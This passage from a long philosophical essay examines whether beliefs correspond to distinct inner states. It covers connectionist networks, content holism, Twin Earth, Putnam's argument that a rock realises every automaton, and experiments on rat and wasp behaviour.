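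If Lewis is right, many beliefs correspond to one stored map, so beliefs do not match stored states one to one. This is not a serious problem for common-sense psychology, because an investigator who could read the map would still know what the woman believed and could predict how her answers would change if one village moved.

### Networks trained on 16 and 17 propositions

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, thought neural networks were a much greater threat. They began with what common sense assumes about beliefs, a three-part view they called propositional modularity.

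- **Beliefs are separate.** Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and nothing else. He could not have had this belief without many others about cars and keys, but he can lose it on its own.
- **Beliefs have meanings that we can use to generalise.** People who see a dog nearby typically come to believe that there is a dog nearby. Common sense therefore treats everyone who believes this as a natural group.
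- **Each belief can play a causal role of its own.** It can help to produce an action or another belief while other relevant beliefs do nothing.

They illustrated the causal role of beliefs with Inspector Clouseau. A butler says that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. He concludes that the butler is lying, though either belief alone would have been enough to lead him there. On the common-sense view, there is normally a fact about whether he relied on his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

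Many older models of memory fit these assumptions. Some store each proposition as a node in a diagram, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A researcher can delete one node without changing the others, and check whether a search of memory reached the node for "cats have paws".

Ramsey and colleagues then built a neural network, Network A, that works differently. It has 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, and the activity of each unit is a number. Each hidden unit multiplies the activity of each input unit by the weight of the connection between them, adds up the results and a constant called its bias, and converts the total into its own activity. The output unit does the same with the activities of the hidden units.

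Each proposition is a string of 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the feature. "Dogs" is 11000011 and "fur" is 00001111, so "Dogs have fur" is 1100001100001111. Ten of the 16 propositions were true, such as "Cats have paws", and six were false, such as "Fish have fleas". The researchers trained the network with backpropagation, a method that repeatedly adjusts the weights and biases to reduce errors in the output. They stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", neither of which was in its training set.

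No part of this network stores only the proposition that dogs have fur. The network's information is in 73 numbers: 64 weights between the input and hidden units, four weights between the hidden units and the output unit, and five biases. The biases and the four output weights affect every answer. The thirteenth input unit is on for "fur", but also for "fleas", "legs" and "fins", so its weights affect ten of the 16 answers. Every connection that carries a signal for "Dogs have fur" also carries one for several other propositions.

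Network B had the same design and training, except that its training set included a seventeenth proposition, "Fish have eggs". Ramsey and colleagues found that the two networks differed in many places throughout their weights and biases. In a model with a node for each proposition, the extra proposition would have added one node.

Either network could be a simple model of someone who believes that dogs have fur, and so could any number of others with slightly different training sets. Ramsey and colleagues argued that, when described in terms of units and weights, these networks share no feature that would support generalisations about them all. The people who believe that dogs have fur would therefore be an arbitrary group to a connectionist psychologist.

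They concluded that if human memory works like a certain kind of network, there are no beliefs, but they took no position on whether it does. Networks of this kind spread each piece of information over many weights, and their hidden units do not individually stand for anything. The conclusion also requires that researchers intend these networks as theories of psychology, and not just as descriptions of how the brain runs some other psychological program. Anyone who is certain that there are beliefs can therefore accept the conditional and conclude that memory is not like Network A.

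To conclude that there are no beliefs because there are no separate states, Ramsey and colleagues needed to show that common sense is wrong in a way that leaves nothing for the word "belief" to refer to. Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, but they exist, whereas phlogiston, a substance that chemists once used to explain burning, does not. Ramsey and colleagues thought the test was whether the new theory contains anything similar enough to the old item to be identified with it, and admitted that this is a judgement call. The philosopher William Lycan was willing to call an inner state a "belief" even if it had few of the properties that common sense gives beliefs. They replied that, by such a liberal standard, phlogiston would exist too, because we could say it was really oxygen.

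### Looking for separate beliefs in a network

Some critics objected that human memory is nothing like these networks. A person can learn where the car keys are from a single sentence, whereas a network may need extensive retraining to acquire one new proposition. The critics may be right, but this would only show that the argument's assumption that human memory works like these networks is false. The argument could still be valid.

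Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a separate code for each proposition might be hidden in the weights, and that finding one would seriously undermine their case, but they thought critics had to give some reason to expect it. Their seventeenth proposition, "Fish have eggs", provides a small reason. The code for "eggs" is 11001000, and every other feature's code begins with two zeros. The ninth and tenth input units, which carry those first two digits, are therefore on only for "Fish have eggs", and someone could set the eight weights from these units to zero without affecting the other 16 answers. The network might or might not then reject "Fish have eggs". This separation is an accident of the coding, and a different code for "eggs" could remove it.

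Other critics suggested that the belief is a pattern of activity in the hidden units. When Network A receives "Dogs have fur", the four hidden units have the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Ramsey and colleagues answered that this pattern disappears when the input does, and that the network can have only one such pattern at a time, whereas people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, along with thousands of other things. Block and the philosopher Frank Jackson then suggested, roughly, that the belief is a lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that the same weights underlie all of the network's dispositions. They could make no sense of the idea that Clouseau's disposition concerning the hotel was active while his disposition concerning the train was inactive.

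The philosopher Andy Clark argued that they were looking at the wrong level of description. Researchers can group the patterns of activity in a network's hidden units by similarity, and networks with very different weights sometimes group their inputs similarly. Networks A and B may therefore have something in common that a list of weights does not show. If so, people who believe that dogs have fur need not be an arbitrary collection. But the grouping does not show that one belief can be active while another is idle.

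Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel addressed this point in 1994 by offering a network as a counterexample. They took Ramsey and colleagues to assume that if the connections that store one belief are active, so is every other belief that those connections store. A reply of this kind can succeed only if it is possible to identify what each belief contributes. One could test this on Network A by looking for the smallest change to its weights that makes it reject "Dogs have legs" while keeping its other 15 answers. Suppose this change also makes it reject "Cats have legs", which was not in the training set, but a similar change aimed at "Fish have fins" does not. It would then be reasonable to say that the network was relying on the proposition about dogs. The side effects matter because, with 73 numbers to adjust, it may be easy to find some change that alters one answer. Researchers now look for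 comparable states in language models, partly with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information off a network's internal activity.

### Does common sense say anything about storage?

In 1990 Jackson and Philip Pettit defended common-sense psychology by arguing that it is about the roles beliefs play, not how the brain stores them. Bogdan (1993), in *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, likewise denied that common sense is committed to any definite architecture of the mind, and regarded it as a social practice of using and sharing information about other people. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* adds that quantum physics does not confirm our everyday picture of tables and chairs, but doesn't show that there are none.

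This reply gives up Fodor's mapping, because it allows any kind of storage that produces the right behaviour. It also has to explain the Clouseau case. Jackson and Pettit could say that Clouseau relied on his belief about the hotel if he would not have reached his conclusion without it. But without that belief, he might have reached the same conclusion from his belief about the train, so the test could give the wrong answer even if he thought only about the hotel.

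They would do better to appeal to a wider pattern of behaviour. Clouseau gives the hotel as his reason when asked, telephones the hotel rather than the station, and loses confidence when he hears that the hotel has reopened. If a network could do all of this, it would be hard to deny that it had beliefs merely because it stored them together.

Someone who agrees with Davidson that acting for a reason involves a particular cause will say that something involving the hotel and not the train must also have happened in Clouseau's head. In that case common sense does make a claim about inner processes, but the claim is about what happened when he drew the conclusion. A network that stores everything in the same weights can still have different patterns of activity on different occasions.

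## Whether a belief's content depends on the other beliefs, 1975–1998

When the philosopher Stephen Stich was a child, his family employed a woman he calls Mrs T. She had followed politics closely in her youth and was deeply shocked by the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901. In her seventies her memory began to fail, though her reasoning seemed as sharp as ever. At first she forgot where she had left her knitting, but later she could not say what a president did or who George Washington was. Stich (1983), in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, reconstructs a conversation from a few weeks before her death. When he asked what had happened to McKinley, she answered that he was assassinated. But she did not know whether McKinley was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or what dying was, and she could not say whether she had died herself.

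Stich asked people whether Mrs T still believed that McKinley was assassinated, and nearly all of them said no. Yet some theories that treat beliefs as sentences in a belief box imply that she did. On what he calls a narrow causal theory, two inner sentences are of the same type if they would interact in the same way with other mental states, stimuli and behaviour, even if the person doesn't currently have those other mental states. Someone who has never heard of Socrates cannot use "all men are mortal" to infer that Socrates was mortal, but he would if he learned that Socrates was a man. The theory therefore counts his sentence as the same type as everyone else's.

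Stich then supposed, admittedly as speculation, that the illness had simply erased sentences from Mrs T's belief box. Her sentence about McKinley could still do everything it used to do. If somebody restored the missing sentences about death, she would again infer that McKinley was dead. So the theory implies that she never lost the belief. If common sense is right that she did lose it, the belief disappeared while the inner state stayed the same, so beliefs and inner states cannot be matched one to one.

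A defender of the theory could question whether she had lost only stored sentences. "Assassinated people are dead" might have been a rule she used for drawing conclusions rather than a sentence in her belief box. If she had lost a rule, she could no longer draw all the same conclusions from her sentence about McKinley, and the defender could agree that the belief was gone. To settle this, we would have to decide which inferences are part of having the belief.

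Other cases are less clear. When Stich's eight-year-old son said that E = mc², Stich was strongly inclined to think the boy's belief was radically different from a physicist's. He also imagined future scientists with a very different theory of hydrogen, who say that the *Hindenburg* exploded because it was filled with hydrogen. When asked whether these scientists believe what we do, most people want to answer "yes and no".

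Common sense can also be less strict than the causal theory. If a blind man and a sighted man both hear that there is a cat in the next room, most people say that the two men acquire the same belief, although only the sighted man could have acquired it by looking. Stich warned that such intuitions shift with how a question is put, and he would not rest his case on them alone.

### The same inside, but different beliefs

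In Mrs T's case, the difference lay in her other beliefs. Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, had already argued that what people mean can also depend on their surroundings. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet like Earth except that its lakes and taps contain XYZ instead of H₂O. XYZ is his abbreviation for a long, complicated chemical formula. The liquid looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the English speakers there call it "water".

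Putnam imagined the two planets in 1750, before anyone on either knew the chemistry. A man called Oscar on Earth and his double on Twin Earth have the same feelings and the same thoughts running through their heads. Putnam held that Oscar's word "water" nevertheless applied to H₂O and his double's to XYZ, just as the words would two centuries later.

Putnam's argument about the meanings of words extends to beliefs. Suppose a traveller brings a glass of XYZ to Earth and shows it to Oscar, then takes it back and shows it to Oscar's double. Each man says "There is water in that glass", and only the double is right. One belief is true of the glass and the other is false, so the two men cannot believe the same thing. A computational state specified only by what is inside the head would be the same in both, so it does not determine what they believe.

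Putnam held that people who point at a lake and call it water mean the word to cover whatever is the same liquid, and that they can be wrong about which samples qualify. An eighteenth-century speaker who called XYZ "water" would therefore have been mistaken. This was his reply to the possible objection that the word covered both liquids in 1750 and that chemists later narrowed its meaning. The philosopher Ian Hacking, reviewing Putnam's later work in the London Review of Books in 1989, noted that the argument relies on the details of Putnam's theory of words for substances, and thought that more readers would accept its conclusion than find the argument compelling.

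The story also has a flaw: human bodies are mostly water, so the two men could not match molecule for molecule. Putnam's other examples avoid this. He could not tell an elm from a beech and had exactly the same idea of both, but when he said "elm" he still meant elms.

Stich says that Americans call one salad plant "chicory" and another "endive", and that the British use the two names the other way round. In his example, John, an American, and Robin, an Englishman, have never seen either plant, but each has heard that "chicory" is bitter and turns down a salad by saying "No thanks, chicory is bitter." Most people Stich asked felt strongly inclined to say that the two men had different beliefs, and more weakly inclined to say that they had the same one. Nearly all agreed that if they were reporting in Chinese what Robin believed, they would use the Chinese word for endive.

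### A narrower notion of content

John and Robin seem to have the same belief because they refuse the salad for the same reason, just as both Oscars reach for a glass because they are thirsty. Some philosophers concluded that psychology should use narrow content, meaning whatever content two people must share if they are exactly alike inside. Wide content also depends on their surroundings. With narrow content, psychologists could explain why both Oscars drink without first finding out what the liquid in each glass is made of.

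Putnam distinguished narrow from wide psychological states. Jealousy in its ordinary sense is wide, because a man can be jealous only of someone who exists. A narrow version would have to allow him to be jealous of a hallucination. Putnam thought the narrow version was worth constructing only if psychologists could state laws in terms of narrow states alone, and he took three centuries of failure as strong evidence that they could not.

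Narrow content also cannot be true or false. As Block points out, Oscar's belief "water contains hydrogen" is true, while his double's belief in the same words is false if XYZ contains no hydrogen, yet the two beliefs share their narrow content. So even if each narrow content corresponded to one computational state, this would not be a mapping for beliefs as people ordinarily attribute them, since those are true or false.

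Block adds an argument that narrow content would change all the time. Twins grow up in different communities, where "grug" means beer in one and whisky in the other. At ten, neither has learned anything that distinguishes the two drinks, and they are alike inside, so their narrow content for "grug" is the same. By twelve, one knows that grug is beer and the other knows that it is whisky. If their narrow contents now differ, ordinary, trivial information has changed them. The argument assumes that they differ, but one could say that each boy has learned a new fact about grug and that the content of the word has stayed the same. One would then have to explain which facts can change the content and which cannot.

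### Putnam against his own theory

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Putnam rejected the functionalism he had proposed in the 1960s. He applied his old argument against brain-state theories to computational states, arguing that a Thai speaker and an English speaker could both believe that there are a lot of cats in the neighbourhood without sharing a computational state. Because of Twin Earth, he allowed functionalists to include the believer's surroundings in the system they described, but he thought the theory still failed.

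One reason is that people reach and use the same belief by different routes. The Thai speaker may think of a typical cat as Siamese, and an ancient Egyptian may have thought that cats were divine. They would accept different things as evidence of cats, and would do different things on finding one. Different species could be further apart still. Putnam pointed out that they might need different amounts of evidence before they generalised. In a simple rule of the kind that Carnap studied, a creature that has tried n red berries and found s of them bitter gives the next one this probability of being bitter:

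(s + λ/2) ÷ (n + λ)

The number λ measures its caution. If λ is 2, eight bitter berries in a row raise the probability to 9 ÷ 10, or 90%. If λ is 100, they raise it only to 58 ÷ 108, or 54%, and it takes 400 to reach 90%. Creatures that are hard to poison could safely wait that long.

These creatures' programs may differ in more than a single number. Putnam noted that caution could depend on the evidence in different ways, and that two species might disagree about which things are similar enough to count as evidence for one another. Their programs could then have different numbers of states and different rules for moving between them, and there might be no way to find one program inside the other. A translator could still have good reason to say that both species believe red berries are bitter.

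A functionalist can reply that people with the same belief need not share a computational state, as long as some computable relation groups together all the states that count as having that belief. Putnam had seriously considered this version of functionalism. If people can tell that the Thai word "meew" means "cat", and people are computers of some sort, then some program must be able to make the same judgments.

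Putnam answered that translators have no fixed test for this and must judge whether it is reasonable to overlook the differences between a foreigner's beliefs and their own. To translate a term in physics, they also have to follow the physics. A definition that covered every possible believer would therefore have to account for every theory that any intelligent creature could devise, and no human being could write such a definition. Putnam compared this with Kurt Gödel's work on mathematical proof. If a formal system captured everything that mathematicians could prove, they could not prove that the system was sound. Putnam thought that reason can likewise go beyond any formal account it gives of interpretation.

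He admitted that this fell short of a strict proof. His argument also better supports the claim that nobody could find the relation than the claim that it doesn't exist. A psychologist who wants to know what human believers have in common does not need a definition that covers every possible creature. Hacking suspected that the book would disturb cognitive scientists less than they expected, because they worked piecemeal and had never shared Putnam's desire for a single theory of everything.

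### Whether a rock runs every program

Putnam argued that no single functional description of a person is the right one, not even one that nobody can identify, because there are too many to choose from. In an appendix he offered a proof that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states. An open system is one that outside influences such as light and gravity can reach. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the proof using a rock as the example.

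1. Outside influences keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice.
2. Take the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07. Let s1 be the collection of all the total states that the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the collection for the second minute, and so on. No total state belongs to two collections.
3. Choose an automaton that alternates between states A and B. Say that the rock is in state A whenever it is in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and in state B whenever it is in s2, s4 or s6.
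4. The rock now alternates between A and B, as the automaton does.

By grouping the collections differently, we can make the same rock realise another automaton, such as one that cycles through three states.

| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The rock** | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| **Two-state automaton** | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |
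| **Three-state automaton** | X | Y | Z | X | Y | Z | X |

If the right functional organisation is enough for a mind, rocks have minds. *Computation, implementation, cognition* adds that each human brain would also have infinitely many organisations at once, each making up a different mind.

A rock can't realise a drinks machine, because it doesn't take coins and deliver drinks. For systems with inputs and outputs, Putnam claimed only that a system realises every automaton that would behave as it does. This is still a serious problem for functionalists, because it would leave them with no inner organisation to add to the behaviourists' account.

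Chalmers answered that the rock only happens to pass through the right states. A drinks machine fits its table only if it *would* respond correctly to every coin in every state. If the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock might have entered a physical state outside the seven collections. Most automata also have states they do not enter on a particular run, and nothing in Putnam's construction corresponds to them. Chalmers compared the rock to a videotape of his life, which could pass through the same sequence of states as he did without thinking anything.

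He then found that this requirement alone is too easy to meet. An object can match any automaton that has no inputs, including the states the automaton never enters, if it contains a clock that ticks reliably and a dial that stays wherever somebody sets it. Each setting of the dial starts a separate, dependable series of states, and there are enough of these series to cover the whole automaton. To match an automaton with inputs, the object also needs a record of everything that has happened to it.

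Chalmers described a machine that calculates whether each number it receives is prime, then prints zero whatever the answer. A second, idle machine prints zero without calculating anything. If the idle machine has a dial and keeps a list of its inputs, every possible history of inputs puts it into a different physical state. If we pair each of these states with the state the calculating machine would be in after the same history, the idle machine counts as realising the calculation.

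Chalmers concluded that the fault was treating a whole state as a single item with no parts. He proposed describing minds with combinatorial-state automata, whose states are lists of component values. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the system must respond correctly to every combination of values, including those that never occur. Three components with ten possible values each have 1,000 combinations. A system could still meet these requirements trivially if every component recorded the whole previous state, but a system with three components would then triple in size at every step, reaching about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps.

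He admitted that such cheats were still conceivable and that his account needed a further condition to exclude them. He also thought that requiring separate regions might be too strict, because ordinary computers move data around in memory.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replied with a more modest claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open system realises the trace of a program, which is the series of states the program goes through on one run. The question is then whether what *would* have happened makes any difference to a mind. It is hard to see why it should for a feeling. Chalmers mentions the philosopher Tim Maudlin's argument that blocking a connection which is not in use should not change what someone is experiencing. But what someone believes depends a great deal on what she would say and do if things were otherwise, so Chalmers's answer is more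 convincing for belief than for pain.

Chalmers gives good reason to deny that rocks share our beliefs, but he does not rebut Putnam's earlier argument, because people who share a belief may still have different computational organisations.

### If every belief matters to every other

Block reports the main objections that Fodor and Ernest Lepore raised against content holism in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992). If a belief's content depends on all of the believer's other beliefs, two people who disagree about anything share no beliefs. Suppose a belief's content depends on 1,000 others, and two people have an independent 99% chance of agreeing about each. The chance that they agree about all 1,000 is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If the content depended on only five others, the chance would be 95%.

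On the holist view, even one person could hardly change her mind. In Block's example, someone believes that the sculptor Bernini stole the lead from the Pantheon and later rejects this. She now draws different conclusions from the sentence "Bernini stole the lead", so a holist must say that its meaning has changed and that she isn't rejecting what she used to believe. Disagreement between two people is just as puzzling, for the same reason.

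Fodor and Lepore also denied that there was a good argument for holism. One argument starts from the plausible claim that a belief's content depends on some other beliefs. For example, nobody can believe that McKinley was assassinated without some beliefs about death. But many philosophers, following Quine, doubt that there is a principled distinction between what is true by virtue of meaning, such as that bachelors are unmarried, and what merely happens to be true. Without this distinction, the argument goes, there is no way to separate the beliefs that fix a content from those that don't, so all of them must fix it.

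Block defends holism but agrees that this argument is fallacious. No exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, but it does not follow that everyone is bald. Mrs T's case also supports only the weaker claim. At an earlier stage of her illness she had forgotten how long a president's term was, and few people would have said that she had therefore stopped believing that McKinley was assassinated. The later conversation is so striking because she had forgotten what death is.

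Molecularists can accept all of this, since they hold that a belief's content depends on only a few others, but they have to say which ones. Block argues that the connections they choose need not be true by virtue of meaning. He imagines a planet where people use "water" for H₂O, but most of the things they call "liquids" are fine-grained solids that only look liquid. "Water is a liquid" would then be false in their language, even if the inference from "water" to "liquid" was central to their thinking.

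Fodor preferred atomism, the view that a belief's content doesn't depend on the person's other beliefs. On this view, people can easily share beliefs and disagree. But an atomist must either accept that Mrs T still believed that McKinley was assassinated or find another reason to deny it.

Block and the philosopher Gilbert Harman suggested that holists should replace sameness of content with degrees of similarity. On this view, a woman who gives up her belief about Bernini rejects something very similar to what she used to believe. Block compares this to replacing all-or-nothing belief with degrees of confidence. Someone may be 99% confident of each of 100 independent claims but only 37% confident that they are all true. She seems to contradict herself if we can say only that she believes or disbelieves a claim, but not if we can say how confident she is. Degrees of similarity would also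 explain why people say "yes and no" about the future scientists, and why there was no particular day on which Mrs T lost her belief.

Block concedes that nobody has said what the dimensions of similarity are. Counting the beliefs two people share would not help much, because we would first need to know when two beliefs are the same. One solution is a two-factor theory, which separates what a belief refers to from its role in the believer's thinking. We could first establish that two people are both thinking about death, say, and then compare how they reason about it.

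Fodor and Lepore's remaining objection is that holism rules out psychological laws. They argue that "The belief that one is in immediate danger causes the release of adrenaline" cannot be a law if no two people ever have that belief. Block answers that a law can cover many beliefs without naming any of them. His example is that if someone wants a goal and believes a certain action is required for it, she will try to perform that action. This can be true of everyone even if no two people ever have exactly the same goal. He compares the claim about adrenaline to "large slippery rocks on mountain-tops can damage cars on roads below", which is true and useful but not a law of physics.

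He accepts that a fully holistic mental state would be rare and short-lived, like the total state of a computer, which includes the contents of every register and every cell on its disk. Exact laws govern how one total state of the computer leads to the next. But people explaining what a computer is doing mostly use rougher descriptions, because the same total state hardly ever occurs twice.

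## What counts as flexible behaviour in animals and infants, 1978–2025

Mrs T could still say that McKinley was assassinated, but she could do almost nothing else with the information. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) argued that healthy people also have many states that are cut off from most of what they think. He called them subdoxastic ("doxastic" means "relating to belief"). They help produce beliefs but are not beliefs themselves.

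English speakers can usually tell at once whether a new sentence is grammatical, though they may not be able to say why. Stich supposed, for the sake of argument, that a speaker's brain stores a grammatical rule r and uses it to make this judgment. A linguist may believe that r is correct. Suppose the speaker and the linguist both come to believe that if r is correct, Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. The linguist will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but the speaker won't, even though r is stored in her brain.

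E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a girl, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. They regularly found her more attractive in the retouched one but could not say why. Some state in the men must have registered the size of her pupils, but it had little influence on anything except this judgement. Stich thought that a man who also noticed that her earlobes were enlarged would be unlikely to combine this with the information about her pupils and conclude that several of her features were larger.

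Beliefs, by contrast, are what Stich called "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can lead to almost any other, given the right further beliefs. He added that people can normally report their beliefs and become conscious of them. Rats and babies can't give such reports, so researchers have to look mainly at how widely the animal or child uses a piece of information.

Harman objected that perception seems to involve inference from the moment light hits the retina. If only beliefs can take part in inference, then even the stimulation of the retina is a belief. Stich agreed that these early stages probably involve inference, but concluded that states other than beliefs can take part in it. If psychologists called all these states beliefs, they would need a new word for the ones that people can report and combine freely. This is a good reply, but it doesn't settle which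 states count as beliefs, because isolation comes in degrees. For example, the speaker's rule does contribute to some beliefs, such as those about what other people have just said.

### A rat and a person who avoid the same food

In 1981 the philosopher Gareth Evans applied a similar standard to an animal. *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) describes his example, a rat that has been ill after eating a certain food and now avoids it. It is natural to say that the rat believes the food is poisonous. A person with this belief may avoid the food too, but she may also keep it away from her family, or give it to them if she wants to be rid of them. She may take a little every day to build up immunity, or enough to make herself too ill to keep an unwelcome appointment.

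The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* quotes Evans's principle that a belief must be "at the service of many distinct projects". When a rat avoids a food that once made it ill, its state serves only one project. Saying that the rat believes the food is poisonous therefore adds nothing to saying that the food once made the rat ill and that the rat now avoids it.

Wright describes behaviour that might persuade us that the rat believes the food is poisonous. She could move some of it to the place where a rival usually feeds, stop her young from eating it, and put a little in the experimenter's tea. We would need a different desire to explain each act, but the same belief would help explain them all.

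The philosopher John Campbell objected that some knowledge, such as knowledge of the plot structure of *Bleak House*, has few uses. Wright answered that someone who knows the plot can describe it truthfully, lie about it, keep quiet or be sarcastic, depending on what else she believes and wants. This answer works for people, who can talk, but it helps less with a rat, which might believe that a food is poisonous and have no desire that would lead it to do anything except avoid the food.

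### Rats that learn to dislike their reward

Experimenters can get round this by giving a rat a second way to use what it knows. The psychologists Adams and Dickinson did so in 1981 with a method called outcome devaluation:

1. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for food pellets.
2. The experimenters make some of the rats ill after they eat the pellets, by injecting them with lithium chloride. The other rats go on liking the pellets.
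3. All the rats can press the lever again, but pressing it now delivers nothing.
4. In a final check, the lever delivers pellets again.

The result in step 3 matters most. Pressing the lever has never made a rat ill, and no pellets arrive in this step to put the rats off. If the rats with the aversion press less than the others, the likely reason is that they have combined two things they learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that the pellets are now unpleasant. Unlike Evans's rat, which avoided only the food that had made it ill, these rats also do less of something that used to get them the food.

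According to *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006), each rat in the 1981 experiments earned 50 pellets, one for each press, then 50 more on a schedule that rewarded about one press in nine. Rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less in step 3.

Adams had found the opposite in 1980, after a different kind of training. His rats had one session with a pellet for every press, then four half-hour sessions in which pellets became available about once a minute. After learning to dislike the pellets, they still pressed as much as the other rats in step 3, when the lever delivered no pellets. They pressed less only when the pellets came back in step 4, so they did have the aversion.

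In 1982 Adams tested whether the amount of training explained this. Some rats earned 100 pellets and others 500, always at one per press. After 100 pellets, rats with the aversion pressed significantly less than rats without it, but after 500 there was no such difference. In step 4, both groups with the aversion pressed less, so the heavily trained rats had also learned that the pellets were bad.

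Psychologists usually call the heavily trained behaviour a habit, because the sight of the lever sets it off whether or not the rat still wants the pellets. Adams's other experiments that year do not fit well with the idea that habits come from repeating an action.

| Training | Less pressing in step 3 after the pellets became unpleasant? |
|---|---|
| 100 pellets for 100 presses | Yes |
| 500 pellets for 500 presses | No |
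| 100 pellets for about 500 presses, over 2 days | Yes |
| 100 pellets for about 500 presses, over 10 days | No |
| 100 pellets for about 550 presses, after nine sessions of free pellets with no lever | No |

The rats in the two middle rows, both with 500 presses and 100 pellets, differed only in how Adams spread out their training. The free pellets also seem to have mattered, because rats given the same lever training without the free pellets did press less.

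Heavy training doesn't always have this effect. Nelson reports that in 1985 Colwill and Rescorla trained rats on several actions with different rewards and found that even a heavily trained action remained sensitive to the value of its reward. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues also found that sensitivity lasted, and even seemed to grow, when the number of pellets depended on the number of presses (*Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, 2021). Dickinson suggested that rats form habits when they stop noticing a connection between how much they press and how much food they get. This fits a 1983 experiment in which rats became insensitive sooner if pellets depended on the passing of time.

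Two rats may press the same lever at the same speed for the same pellets, although only one would stop if the pellets became unpleasant. Nobody could tell them apart by watching them press. "It is pressing because it wants the food" is a good explanation only of the rat that would stop, even though it sounds right for both.

A rat that presses out of habit may still know that pressing brings pellets. When Coutureau and Killcross temporarily inactivated a small region at the front of the brain in heavily trained rats, the rats became sensitive to the value of their food again. Nelson takes this to mean that the knowledge had survived but the brain had been suppressing its influence. If so, the rats had a belief they were not using, just as, on the common-sense view, Inspector Clouseau can have a belief about the train and not use it.

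### A test for beliefs and desires

Experiments like these help with Chisholm and Geach's problem that beliefs and desires affect behaviour only in combination. Bennett (1990) concluded in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* that animal researchers must look at whole classes of situations, because "one-shot deals are uninterpretable". An experimenter can go further and change what the animal wants without changing what it knows about the lever.

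In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), Heyes and Dickinson defend a rule they proposed in 1990, that we should explain an animal's action by a belief and a desire only if experiments show that the action depends on both. The action must change when its outcome becomes more or less valuable to the animal, as in the devaluation experiments, to show that it depends on a desire. It must also change when it no longer produces that outcome, to show that it depends on a belief about what it achieves.

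One way to test for the belief is an omission schedule, in which the action prevents the reward. In a 1998 experiment that Nelson describes, rats earned either 120 or 360 pellets on each of two levers. The experimenters then delivered sugar solution at intervals, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. The rats with less training learned to press that lever less than the other, while the rats with more training kept pressing both. So whether a rat passes the test can depend on how much training it has had.

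The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected to the rule, and Heyes and Dickinson report and respond to their objections. One objection concerned Hershberger's experiment, in which a food bowl moved away from chicks when they approached and came nearer when they retreated. The chicks kept chasing the bowl, which Heyes and Dickinson had taken as a sign that they did not act on a belief about how to reach food. But the chicks still reached the bowl about 30% of the time, and Allen and Bekoff suggested that this might be enough to sustain the belief that approaching it worked.

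Heyes and Dickinson replied with the record of a pigeon that had learned to peck at a small light because the light signalled food. On an omission schedule, each peck cancelled the food, and the pigeon eventually stopped pecking. Food then followed the light again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Getting food without pecking should have weakened any belief that pecks brought food, but it made the pigeon start pecking again. This answer is convincing for the pigeon, and it extends to the chicks if their approaches came and went in the same way.

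Allen and Bekoff also argued, as Quine had about science, that no single experiment can refute a hypothesis about an animal's mind. Heyes and Dickinson agreed and gave an example. An experimenter might expect rats that had worked for sugar solution when hungry to work differently for it when thirsty. Dickinson and Dawson found that they did so only if they had already drunk the solution while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this would have concluded that rats without this experience weren't acting on a desire, when they just hadn't learned what the solution was like when they were thirsty.

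Heyes and Dickinson worried more about crediting animals with beliefs they lack than about overlooking beliefs they have. They said that if every failed test can be explained away, people will end up attributing beliefs to sunflowers that turn towards the light. Allen and Bekoff wanted researchers to give more weight to an animal's evolutionary history and natural surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson answered that natural selection can make an animal's behaviour look reasonable in those surroundings even if the animal does no reasoning, so only its behaviour in unusual surroundings can show whether it reasons.

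Some people will reject the rule whatever the experiments find. Starzak and Newen write in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals* that disagreement about what beliefs are has mainly driven the debate. A philosopher who thinks, as Davidson did, that belief requires language will not accept that a rat has beliefs even if it passes two lever tests.

### The digger wasp

The stock example of behaviour that looks intelligent only in normal surroundings comes from digger wasps of the genus *Sphex*. The female brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside as if to check that all is well, then comes out and drags it in. In the nineteenth century the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short distance while a wasp was inside. She came out, dragged it back to the entrance and went in again. Fabre reported doing this 40 times,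 always with the same result.

Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the wasp famous as an example of a mindless routine. In 2013 the philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the story to its origins and found that the evidence had been mixed from the start. Fabre had repeated the experiment on another colony, where wasps stopped making the extra check after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in.

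The wasp that checked 40 times is also harder to interpret than the story suggests. Whatever moved the cricket might also have entered the burrow, so checking again would not be foolish. Even if this routine was fixed, she might still be flexible in other ways, such as where she hunts or digs.

### Twenty links or nine

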